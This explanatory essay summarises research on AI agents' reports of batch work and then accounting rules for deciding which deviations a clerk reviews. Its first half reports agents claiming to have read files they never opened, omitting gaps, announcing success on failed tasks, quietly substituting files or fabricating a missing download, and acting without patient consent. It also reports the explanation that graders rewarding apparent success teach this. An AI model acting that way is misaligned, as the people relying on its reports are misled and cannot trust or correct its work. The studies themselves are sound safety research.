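In the main test, the models wrote out each edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for editing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them. They say their setup was not optimised, and given how much Codex helped with the finance tasks, a better one might reverse the result. Newer models probably do better too. The scores of OpenAI's models on this test rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, and OpenAI has since released more models, including GPT-5.6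 Sol. Even in April, 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no loss.

### Simple records with a validator

Updating 50 suppliers is easier than any of these tests. The clerk provides the forms, so the agent doesn't have to find the items itself, unlike in WideSearch. The supplier records don't depend on one another, whereas the items in SkillHorizon do. The agent changes a few fields and leaves the rest alone, whereas in DELEGATE-52 it repeatedly transforms a whole document. The payment system also acts as a validator, a program that checks each result against fixed rules. None of the three tests measures how often an agent gets this kind of record right, so their failure rates are not estimates for this task. The 98% in the example is only an assumption.

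Some of the failures could still carry over to batches of independent records. An agent could stop at the eleventh record, for example. Starting a separate agent for each record, as Codex's batch feature does, should help prevent this, because no single agent can then abandon the whole list. But if the shared instruction is ambiguous, all 50 agents may misread it in the same way.

A validator can greatly improve the odds of getting every record right. Suppose it catches 90% of the agent's mistakes, and each retry has the same 98% chance of success. The failure rate per record falls from 2% to about 0.24%, and the chance of getting all 50 right rises from 36% to 89%. About 85% of the remaining failures would be incorrect first attempts that the validator accepted, like the Harlow Paper record.

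## Do agents say what they left undone?

An agent that stops after 11 of 50 suppliers does little harm if it says so. If it reports "50 of 50 done" instead, the company will send 39 payments to old accounts. When nobody else checks the work, the clerk depends on the agent to report what it left undone.

Agents often don't say what they left undone. The rate varies a lot with the model, the task and the counting method, but researchers keep finding final reports that hide a failure or a gap.

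An overclaim is a statement in a final report that the record of the run contradicts, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. An agent can make a mistake in the work without overclaiming. The agent that saved Harlow Print's account number in Harlow Paper's record made a mistake, but its report was true if it said only that the system had accepted 47 changes. If it also said that it had compared all 47 records with the forms, and the record of the run shows no such comparison, it overclaimed.

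### Reviews of unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a test called OverclaimBench. They gave agents five jobs, each of which was to review a folder of files and write a short brief: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240), and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work (519).

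All five jobs were feasible. The files for each job fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of every proprietary model, and nobody broke a tool or hid a file. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so the agent had an obvious place to mention a gap.

Smyth and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times on each job. Eight were proprietary models running in their developers' own coding software, and four were open-weight models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

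What an agent had read was judged from its tool calls, not its report. A file counted as "touched" if a tool's output included at least one line that appeared in no other file for that job. Listing the file's name wasn't enough, but a search that returned a single such line was. Lines read by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start, also counted.

This test is very lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines. It reported reading all 240, and the test didn't count this as an overclaim. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines.

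Each run got one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw at least one line of every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Admission | It missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Overclaim | It missed files and claimed to have read them all | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

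Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report was misleading, either by omission or by overclaiming. Even if agents had claimed full coverage in all 366 complete reviews, only 47% of all claims of full coverage would have been true.

Some overclaims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions could be subtler. In the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it, yet a reader could easily take "compiled" to mean "reviewed".

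Agents could also report well on what they left undone. In one run, Claude Opus 5 gave an account that a user could act on immediately. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many of these came from each folder, and added, "The 113 unread carried/proofs are the main gap in what I'm telling you."

The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 misled only by claiming full coverage, which it did in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it didn't mention the gap in 66%. Someone who reads only exceptions would miss the gap in both cases, because neither kind of report includes an exception.

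Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that they had left material unread.

These rates apply to five deliberately demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues used large folders with many subfolders partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. An agent processing 50 short forms would probably overclaim less often. They also refined the jobs mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias comparisons between models.

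A program identified the runs that touched every file, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the other 774 using the agent's report and a list of the files the agent had missed. Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts for each of these runs, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. The judge was therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

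### The defects they missed

An unread file matters less if it contains nothing important. Smyth and colleagues therefore planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. They checked whether the agent's report mentioned these defects.

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that skipped files without mentioning it and 58.2% for agents that claimed to have covered more than they had. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 reported reading all 100 files but had opened only 78, and the fraud alarm was in one of the 22 it had not opened.

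The gap between 58.2% and 32.4% partly reflects the different mixtures of jobs and models in each group, not only the effect of skipping files. But there is more direct evidence that reading made the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't.

Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, the highest share of any group. Many of these runs were proof reviews, where the planted errors were harder to find. Users of these agents were still better off than users whose agents overclaimed, because they knew the review was unfinished and could have someone complete it.

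An agent can also read a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, then certified that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

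### Sharing the work among subagents

Splitting the job among subagents is an obvious remedy, and Codex's batch feature does this row by row. Smyth and colleagues tested it with six Claude and GPT models on the same five jobs, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600.

Subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. They also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195.

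But agents with subagents admitted the gap less often, in 12 of their 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 for agents working alone. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports therefore rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, but omissions rose by more. The increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models. For the GPT models, the share was above 90% in both conditions.

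This doesn't prove that delegation made any agent less candid. Subagents may have finished the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap, so that the reviews still unfinished were ones it would have misreported anyway. The main agent may also repeat what its subagents return without checking it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users unverified.

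Readers still did better overall when agents used subagents. The total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Among reports that admitted no gap, 48% of the reviews were complete when agents worked alone, compared with 69% when they used subagents.

### Jobs that can't be finished

In OverclaimBench, an agent could always avoid an awkward admission by doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that option by giving 11 models 200 tasks that each contained an obstacle. For example, the file-reading tool didn't work, the file had nothing to do with the question, or the document the agent had to download didn't exist.

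In research on organisations, "upward deception" means subordinates hiding bad news from their managers. To define it for agents, Guo and colleagues use a function Φ that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception occurs when Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of the run, goal), meaning that the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure. This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

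When the reading tool was broken, Kimi K2 answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the agent couldn't open the file it needed, but the same folder held a readable file with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90% of these tasks.

Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it, and presented it as the download. This would be especially hard to catch in a batch, because the file count would still be correct.

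All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-5, judged the answers, including its own. Some of the tasks required a fixed format such as multiple choice, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment more frequent. An agent that has to answer A, B, C or D has nowhere to write that it couldn't open the file. A batch report that accepts only "done" in its status column would create the same problem. Guo and colleagues also told agents in the prompt not to conceal failures, but this helped only a little.

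### "Done" is less reliable than "failed"

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for the same behaviour in existing tests, which had no obstacles set up to provoke it. Advani calls a run a "false success" if the agent announces success but the final state of the system shows that it failed.

One set of runs came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Advani sorted the failures with a program that looked for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to" in the agent's last message. It classified 616 (36%) as false successes and 753 (44%) as honest failures, and couldn't classify the rest. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

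The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

False claims accounted for nearly half of all failures for the airline and the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the customer in the simulation can check the state of the system independently. Advani had only one such setting, and it may differ from the others in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that agents make fewer false claims when the other party can check.

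The other set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The models are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder), but the results show how much the agent's design matters.

Advani compared four designs. In two of them, all 2,602 statuses that agents wrote were "success", so a user could learn from the status only that the agent had reached the end. In the other two, agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of these claims (71%) were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and by Advani's totals all of those runs had failed.

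So a user could have fully trusted these agents when they reported a failure, but hardly at all when they reported a success. An exception list from such an agent would contain no false alarms but would miss most of the failures. False alarms can occur elsewhere, such as when a payment system saves a change but its reply to the agent gets lost. But agents appear much more likely to report a failure as a success than the reverse.

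### Longer jobs and real users

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on patient advocacy, or helping a patient obtain care that a doctor has recommended. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walking frame, get a prescription, and order the frame from a supplier. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases based on real ones, and each of 14 models attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs.

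At the end of a run, the agent writes a summary that is supposed to link each claim to evidence. Reviewers found 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, but in 233 of those runs (32%) the agent hadn't reached all the required outcomes. When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Another 34% of the summaries described a mixture of finished and open work, and Vasudevan and colleagues left these out of the calculation. The omission matters for exception reporting because a mixed summary is the nearest equivalent of "47 of 50 done". The 32% doesn't measure whether the agents that wrote mixed summaries listed the right items as open. The reviewers also found the summaries hard to classify. Their initial agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect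 agreement.

Agents sometimes broke rules during tasks they correctly reported as complete. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) involved a violation, most often because the agent acted without a permission it needed, such as the patient's consent.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that programmers had received in real sessions and compared the claims in each with the record of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" is broader than overclaiming, because it also covers claims that go beyond what the record supports.

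Yang and colleagues separately collected claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 they classified, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done" while the user's request was still open. In another, an agent correctly added four files to a to-do list but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10.

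These cases include only problems that a user noticed, so less visible false claims may be underrepresented. The sessions also came from programmers who agreed to publish their logs, and agents may behave differently in a company's internal systems.

False claims can also build up when one agent creates another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), by Wang, Qian and colleagues, coding agents built new agents on request. A builder could test its new agent on two sample cases, and the new agent was then scored on hidden cases. New agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the samples averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. Wang and colleagues found that both the builders and the new agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. A clerk who commissions a supplier-updating agent could therefore receive false claims first from the builder and then from the new agent.

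### What the percentages have in common

The headline figures from these studies aren't directly comparable, because each is a share of something different:

| Study | Reports counted | What was wrong with them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews with an unopened file | Claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap | 80.4% |
| Advani, customer service | Failed conversations | Announced success | 36% |
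| Advani, apps | Failed runs with a status | Status was "success" | 75.8% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Clear claims of completion | A required outcome was missing | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | All sampled reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |

The share of failures that an agent hides can differ widely from the share of its "done" claims that are false. In the customer-service simulation, agents succeeded in 82% of conversations and hid at least 36% of their failures. If they claimed success every time they succeeded, only about 7% of their success claims were false. In the AppWorld runs, where agents failed much more often, the equivalent figure was 71%.

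A clerk with a reliable agent would be in a situation close to the customer-service case. Suppose the agent updates 500 suppliers, gets ten wrong, and mentions two of the ten, about the admission rate in OverclaimBench. It reports "498 of 500 done". The report seems trustworthy because more than 98% of the records reported as done are correct, but a clerk who looks only at the two exceptions will miss the other eight failures.

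None of these studies measured that rate for simple records. The agent in this example might mention nine of its ten failures, or none. In SkillHorizon, agents left at least one item unfinished in more than half of runs, but failures on simple records with a validator may be easier to notice and report.

### Comparing the report with the record

Advani tried having a second model read the record to catch false claims, and it worked badly. Five models read customer-service conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating false successes from real ones. The best score was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't help.

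The judges seemed to take confident language as evidence of success, rating conversations that ended with phrases like "successfully processed" as more complete whatever had happened. A much simpler program, which Advani trained on the wording of earlier conversations, scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of all conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or vice versa.

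More recent results are better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any of Advani's judges. It splits a report into claims and looks for evidence for each one in the record of the work, using their classification of admitted false claims as a guide to what to look for. On the sampled reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

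The two studies asked their models different questions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the newer model and how much from checking claims one at a time. Yang and colleagues also point out that their annotations could share errors with the detector. Both rely on the record of the run, so neither can find a failure that the record doesn't show. Finding such failures requires checking the items themselves, for example a sample of the records the agent reported as done.

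### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. If the grader relies on the final report, a confident false claim of success can score as well as a true one, and a report of unfinished work may score worse than both. The grader often gives one score for a whole run, so when a run looks successful, training reinforces any false statements in it along with everything else.

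Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible and cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest an alternative in which the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, nothing in training distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The model would claim work it hadn't done only later, on long and tedious jobs where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

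They didn't test either explanation, and both predict the observed results. Some false claims may also have a more ordinary cause, such as a model losing track of what it has read.

Developers now check their own models for this problem. Anthropic publishes safety documents called system cards with its new releases, and according to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour in coding work.

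OpenAI has also tried to train it away, by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced this training, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. They might have done worse without the training. But the training tasks are more like Guo and colleagues' broken tools than like a long review that the agent could have finished. A model could learn from them to report files it couldn't open without learning to report files it could have read but skipped.

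Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work, so that an agent can't make up for unfinished work with a confident summary. They would also penalize excessive hedging, because otherwise an agent could avoid overclaiming by claiming nothing. They warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

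## When is a deviation worth reporting?

Because agents often leave failures out of their reports, someone has to check at least some of the items. Checking all of them would use up much of the time the agent saved, so whoever sets up the exception report has to decide which deviations are worth a person's attention.

Suppose an agent enters 500 supplier invoices into a company's accounts and gets 2% of them wrong. A clerk's time to compare one entry with the original invoice costs $2. An uncaught error costs $80 on average, including overpayments, late fees and phone calls. A simple program first compares each entry with the supplier's earlier invoices and flags unusual entries for the clerk. It flags 90% of the wrong entries, but also 5% of the correct ones. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate them from its own records.

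### Fixed sums and percentages

Accountants usually decide by rule of thumb, investigating variances above a fixed sum, a percentage of the standard, or both.

The University of Regina textbook chapter *Determining Which Cost Variances to Investigate* describes a fictional ice-cream company whose managers could investigate every variance of at least 10% of the budget. The threshold would be $42,000 for materials, which have a budget of $420,000, and $10,500 for variable overhead. Under this rule, the managers would ignore a $40,000 overspend on materials but investigate a $10,500 saving on overhead.

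A fixed sum has the opposite weakness. If the managers used $42,000 for everything, overhead could run almost 40% over budget before anyone looked. Requiring a variance to exceed both thresholds removes trivial exceptions, but the $40,000 overspend would still go unreported.

The same thing happens with invoices. If the program flagged every invoice at least 10% above the supplier's usual amount, it would flag a $33 invoice from a supplier that normally charges $30 but ignore a $54,000 invoice from one that normally charges $50,000.

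### What chance rarely produces

A 10% deviation means more when the figures are normally steady. Suppose two suppliers each bill about $1,000 a month, with a standard deviation (how far the bills typically fall from their average) of $20 for the first and $150 for the second. A $1,100 bill would be very strange from the first supplier, at five standard deviations above average, but ordinary from the second, at less than one.

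Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, suggested investigating anything more than three standard deviations from the average. If the figures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), chance alone puts only 0.135% of them above the upper limit. According to *The Investigation of Cost Variances Modeled as a Partially Observable Markov Process* (Largay, 1978), Shewhart justified the number three by experience, having found that it gave a reasonable balance between unnecessary investigations and undiscovered trouble.

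Real figures don't always follow the bell curve. *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances* (Gribbin, 1989) tested weekly labour variances from 14 factory departments and ruled out a bell curve for five or six departments, depending on the statistical test. When the same variances were expressed as percentages, the tests ruled it out for at least 12.

There is still a good case for using statistical rules instead of the 10% rule. Koehler tested both kinds on invented figures for 1,000 repetitions of a single operation, and every statistical rule he tried gave better control than the 10% cut-off. The best rule was his own design, and he expected the ranking of the statistical rules to change with the data.

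But most of the entries that a statistical rule flags can be correct, even if the rule flags few of the correct entries. On average, the program in the invoice example flags nine of the ten wrong entries and 24.5 of the 490 correct ones, so the probability that a flagged entry is wrong is 9 / 33.5, or about 27%. People can easily assume it is 95%, because the program flags only 5% of correct entries. Among the 466.5 entries without a flag, an average of one is wrong, or about 0.2%.

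Whether the clerk should check a flagged entry with a 27% chance of being wrong also depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

### The cost rule

In 1961, the accounting researchers Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke weighed the cost of investigating a deviation against the cost of leaving it uninvestigated. Duvall (1967), in *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances*, criticized quality-control methods for not explicitly counting the cost of an investigation or the benefit of correcting what it found.

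For one invoice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Entry is correct | Entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews it | $2 | $2 |
| Clerk doesn't review it | $0 | $80 |

Let p be the probability that the entry is wrong, C the cost of a review and L the loss that a review avoids if the entry is wrong. Reviewing costs C either way. Not reviewing costs nothing with probability 1 − p and L with probability p, so it costs pL on average. Reviewing is cheaper when C < pL, or:

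p > C / L

In the example, C / L is 2 / 80, so the clerk should review any entry with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Without the program, every entry has a 2% chance, so the clerk should review none. The entries the program flags have a 27% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 0.2% chance, so the clerk should review only the flagged ones.

With a cut-off this low, the report should always list items that the agent itself marks as failed, because they are almost certainly wrong and reading a supplier's name costs a few cents.

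L is the loss that a review avoids, which can be less than the loss the error would cause. If the clerk misses a fifth of the errors under review, reviewing a wrong entry saves only $64 on average, and the cut-off rises to 3.1%. If the payment has already gone out and nobody can recover it, a review may save nothing on that invoice. Similarly, Largay argues that even a large or surprising variance matters only if managers can do something profitable about it.

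Duvall's version also handles problems of different sizes. He split each variance into a part managers can control and a part they can't, and used past data to estimate the controllable part. If half of the past variation was controllable and averaged zero, a $1,000 overspend suggests a controllable problem of about $500. He also put a value on favourable variances.

### Changing the loss

The total cost of a policy is what the clerk spends on reviews plus what the missed errors cost. If the clerk reviews the flagged entries, the reviews cost $67 and the one miss costs $80, for a total of $147. Here is how the totals change with the cost of a missed error:

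| Cost of a missed error | Review nothing | Review flagged entries | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50 | $72 | $1,000 |
| $80 | $800 | $147 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $5,000 | $567 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,067 | $1,000 |

The clerk should review only the flagged entries if a missed error costs between $7.44 and $933. Below that range, reviewing nothing is cheapest, and above it, reviewing everything is. The $80 estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing the decision.

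Without the program, the decision would be much more sensitive to the cost of an error. Every entry would have the same 2% chance of being wrong, so the clerk should review nothing if an error costs $99 and everything if it costs $101.

If everything else stays the same, only the flagged entries are worth reviewing as long as the agent gets between about one in 700 and one in five invoices wrong. Above that range, the unflagged entries are worth reviewing too, and below it, even the flagged ones aren't.

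### Time for only 20 reviews

Suppose the clerk has time to review only 20 of the 33 or 34 flagged entries. If nothing distinguishes them, the clerk finds 5.4 errors on average and misses 4.6. The total cost is about $410, compared with $147 for reviewing all the flagged entries.

The 2.5% cut-off no longer helps, because far more than 20 entries pass it. An entry with a 5% chance of being wrong would be worth reviewing if the clerk had time, since the review saves $4 on average and costs $2. But it would take the place of reviewing a flagged entry, which saves $21.50.

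The clerk should rank the entries by expected loss, p × L, where p is the probability of an error and L is the loss it would cause, and review the highest first. An invoice with a 10% chance of a $1,000 error comes before one with a 50% chance of a $40 error, because the expected losses are $100 and $20. If some reviews take longer than others, the clerk should rank by expected loss per minute of review.

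Another option is to look less carefully at more entries. *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models*, a thesis from the University of Houston, notes that earlier work had considered only a full investigation or none, although managers with little time may prefer a partial one. Suppose a quick look costs $1 and catches 70% of errors. The clerk could then cover all the flagged entries in less time than 20 full reviews, and the total cost would fall from $410 to about $330.

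The company could also give the clerk more time. The shortage costs it $263 on this batch, and the missing reviews would take only $27 worth of work.

### Problems that last

Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke's rule uses one figure at a time. In 1969, Dyckman and Kaplan separately published models that also use earlier figures. In both models, a process either works normally or has a fault, and a fault lasts until somebody repairs it.

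Gribbin illustrates Dyckman's model with a process that has a 10% chance each month of developing a fault. A fault raises the process's average monthly costs by $20. Costs also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $20, and an investigation costs $30.

With 11 months left in the year, a repair saves $20 in each month it lasts. The expected saving is $20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹), or about $123. The cut-off is therefore 30 / 123, or 24%.

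In the first month, costs are $3.21 above standard. The probability that the process will be faulty next month, including the chance of a new fault, is 17%, so the manager does nothing. In the second month, costs are $14 above standard. The probability rises to 28%, above the new cut-off of 26%, so the manager investigates.

A $14 variance is less than one standard deviation, so none of the usual statistical rules would flag it. It wouldn't have been enough in the first month either, when it would have given a probability of only 21%, but by the second month the process had had more time to go wrong.

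Kaplan's model adds the option of waiting. If the manager puts off investigating, any fault may cost another $20, but next month's figure will give a better idea of whether there is one. The model uses dynamic programming, which works backward from the last month to find the cheapest choice at each point. For an invoice, waiting makes sense if the supplier's statement will arrive before payment is due, but not if the payment goes out tonight.

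Kaplan's *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* (1975) surveyed this literature and, according to Gribbin, sorted the models by whether they use one observation or several, and by whether they count the costs and benefits of investigating. Dyckman's and Kaplan's models use several observations and count these costs and benefits. Gribbin considers their main weakness to be that they assume a process has only two states and that someone can always restore it to the good one.

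Whether a fault is worth investigating can depend on how long the repair lasts. In four of Gribbin's 18 simulated situations, investigating was never worth the cost. In one of them, a fault cost $20 a month, an investigation cost $60, and a repaired process had an even chance of breaking again each month. A repair gave one fault-free month on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so the manager would have paid $60 to save $20.

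Reviewing an agent's work can also prevent later errors. Suppose one in ten wrong invoice entries comes from a misunderstanding that would cause five more errors in later batches unless the clerk corrects the agent's instructions. Finding a wrong entry would then save $120 on average instead of $80, so the cut-off for reporting would fall from 2.5% to 1.7%.

One fault can also affect several items. In *The Usefulness of Commonality Information in Cost Control Decisions*, Magee (1977) notes that most models consider one process at a time, although variances in different processes may be correlated. He describes a model that uses these correlations. If the clerk finds that the agent misread one supplier's layout, that supplier's other invoices may now be well above the cut-off, even though the program didn't flag them.

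### Why a manager might choose a simple rule

*A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (Magee, 1976) compared seven rules for when to investigate a cost variance and found that the more complicated models didn't save very much. One rule served as a benchmark because it assumed perfect knowledge of whether the process was faulty. According to Gribbin, Kaplan's model was the cheapest of the six that a real manager could use. But investigating whenever costs were more than two standard deviations above standard was only slightly more expensive.

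Gribbin ran a similar comparison with two of Magee's sets of assumptions. He replaced Kaplan's model with a simpler one by Dittman and Prakash that performs almost as well. A fault cost $50 a month and an investigation cost $60. The table shows the average yearly cost, including investigations, over 200 simulated years.

| Rule | 30% chance of a new fault each month | 10% chance of a new fault each month |
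|---|---|---|
| Investigate every unfavourable variance | $644 | $446 |
| More than 10% above standard | $551 | $323 |
| More than one standard deviation above | $475 | $229 |
| More than two standard deviations above | $434 | $151 |
| Dyckman | $415 | $161 |
| Dittman and Prakash | $430 | $166 |
| Perfect knowledge | $407 | $127 |

The rule of two standard deviations cost $19 more than Dyckman's model when faults were common and $10 less when they were rare. The $10 difference could easily be due to chance, since costs varied a lot from year to year. Setting up the complicated model could cost a company more than either difference.

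A simple rule can work well if its threshold is about right. In this simulation, the 10% rule was as simple as the rule of two standard deviations but cost more than twice as much when faults were rare, probably because 10% was too low a threshold and led to many unnecessary investigations.

Jacobs tested six models in a field experiment in 1978, and Gribbin reports that none was consistently best. Models that used several observations did somewhat better than those that used one. Jacobs measured physical quantities, so the results may not apply to costs.

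Some accountants had suggested that managers didn't use the complicated models because they didn't know about them, or because the models didn't describe real costs. Magee's results suggested another explanation, that a manager who cares about all the costs may reasonably prefer a simpler rule. So may one whose bosses look only at operating results or at how often the manager stays within budget.

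The same incentives could distort the review of an agent's work. If a manager's bosses judge her on payment errors and another department pays for the reviews, she would do best to have all 500 invoices reviewed, even though reviewing the unflagged ones costs $933 and prevents one $80 error. A manager whose bosses judge her only on how quickly she processes invoices would do best to have none reviewed.

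### How defence programmes set their thresholds

On major US weapons contracts, someone has to explain in writing any cost overrun or delay that crosses a threshold. Hoang and Quick (1993) studied how these thresholds were set in practice for their master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*. They interviewed six people with first-hand knowledge of the process and read nine contractors' descriptions of their own control systems.

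None of the interviewees knew of the models. They used their own judgment or copied the thresholds from an earlier contract. One recalled agreeing on thresholds in a negotiation and writing them on the back of his business card. One contractor's document had more than 300 pages, including four on the requirement to analyse variances, but not one sentence on how to set a threshold. The figures that documents did suggest were round, such as 10% and 1,000 hours.

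Six interviews are too few to show what the whole Defense Department did, but Hoang and Quick also cite earlier surveys that found problems with the thresholds. In a 1984 study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, contractors complained that they had to analyse variances so often that they had little time for the contract work. Government staff cared less about the thresholds than about the quality of the explanations, which they considered poor. The two complaints may be related, since people who have to explain too many variances will probably explain them badly.

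A 1979 industry survey criticised contracts that kept the same thresholds throughout. It found that this drew attention to minor variances in cheap items and away from major ones in expensive items. A US Army study proposed changing the thresholds according to how much work had been done relative to the estimated final cost.

Congress also has thresholds for reporting. According to Hoang and Quick, if a weapon's unit cost rises more than 15% above its baseline, the head of the responsible service must report to Congress. If it rises more than 25%, the Secretary of Defense must also assure Congress that the programme is essential and that no cheaper alternative exists. The more demanding response has the higher threshold, as the cost rule would recommend, but that doesn't mean anyone calculated either percentage.

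Hoang and Quick blame a lack of training and recommend teaching staff about the models. Magee's results suggest that such training might not save much if the existing thresholds were already sensible. But those results don't justify copying thresholds from the last contract, because the right threshold depends on the current contract's costs.

### When nobody knows the loss

The cost rule depends on L, which people rarely know in advance. Largay calls this the major difficulty with Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke's model, because L depends on how often a problem would recur and how long the correction would last. In *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge*, Magee (1977) also notes that users of these models seldom know all the figures they need, especially the average cost when something is wrong.

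Someone who uses a percentage rule still assumes a loss, but without stating it. Suppose a clerk spends $2 reviewing any invoice at least 10% above the usual amount, and an invoice right at that threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong. The clerk is acting as if a missed error costs $2 / 0.05, or $40. If the 5% applies to invoices of every size, the clerk is assuming the same $40 loss for a $100 overcharge on a $1,000 invoice and a $10,000 overcharge on a $100,000 one.

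The clerk also doesn't need to know L exactly. In the example, it's enough to know that a missed error costs between $7.44 and $933. People who can't say what an average error costs can often say whether it falls in that range.

Some of a manager's errors may matter more than others. Gribbin calculated the effect of wrongly assuming that variances follow the bell curve. With Dittman and Prakash's model, this mistake added at most $4 to yearly costs of $64 to $493. Getting the standard deviation wrong could also raise costs, and mattered more when investigations were expensive.

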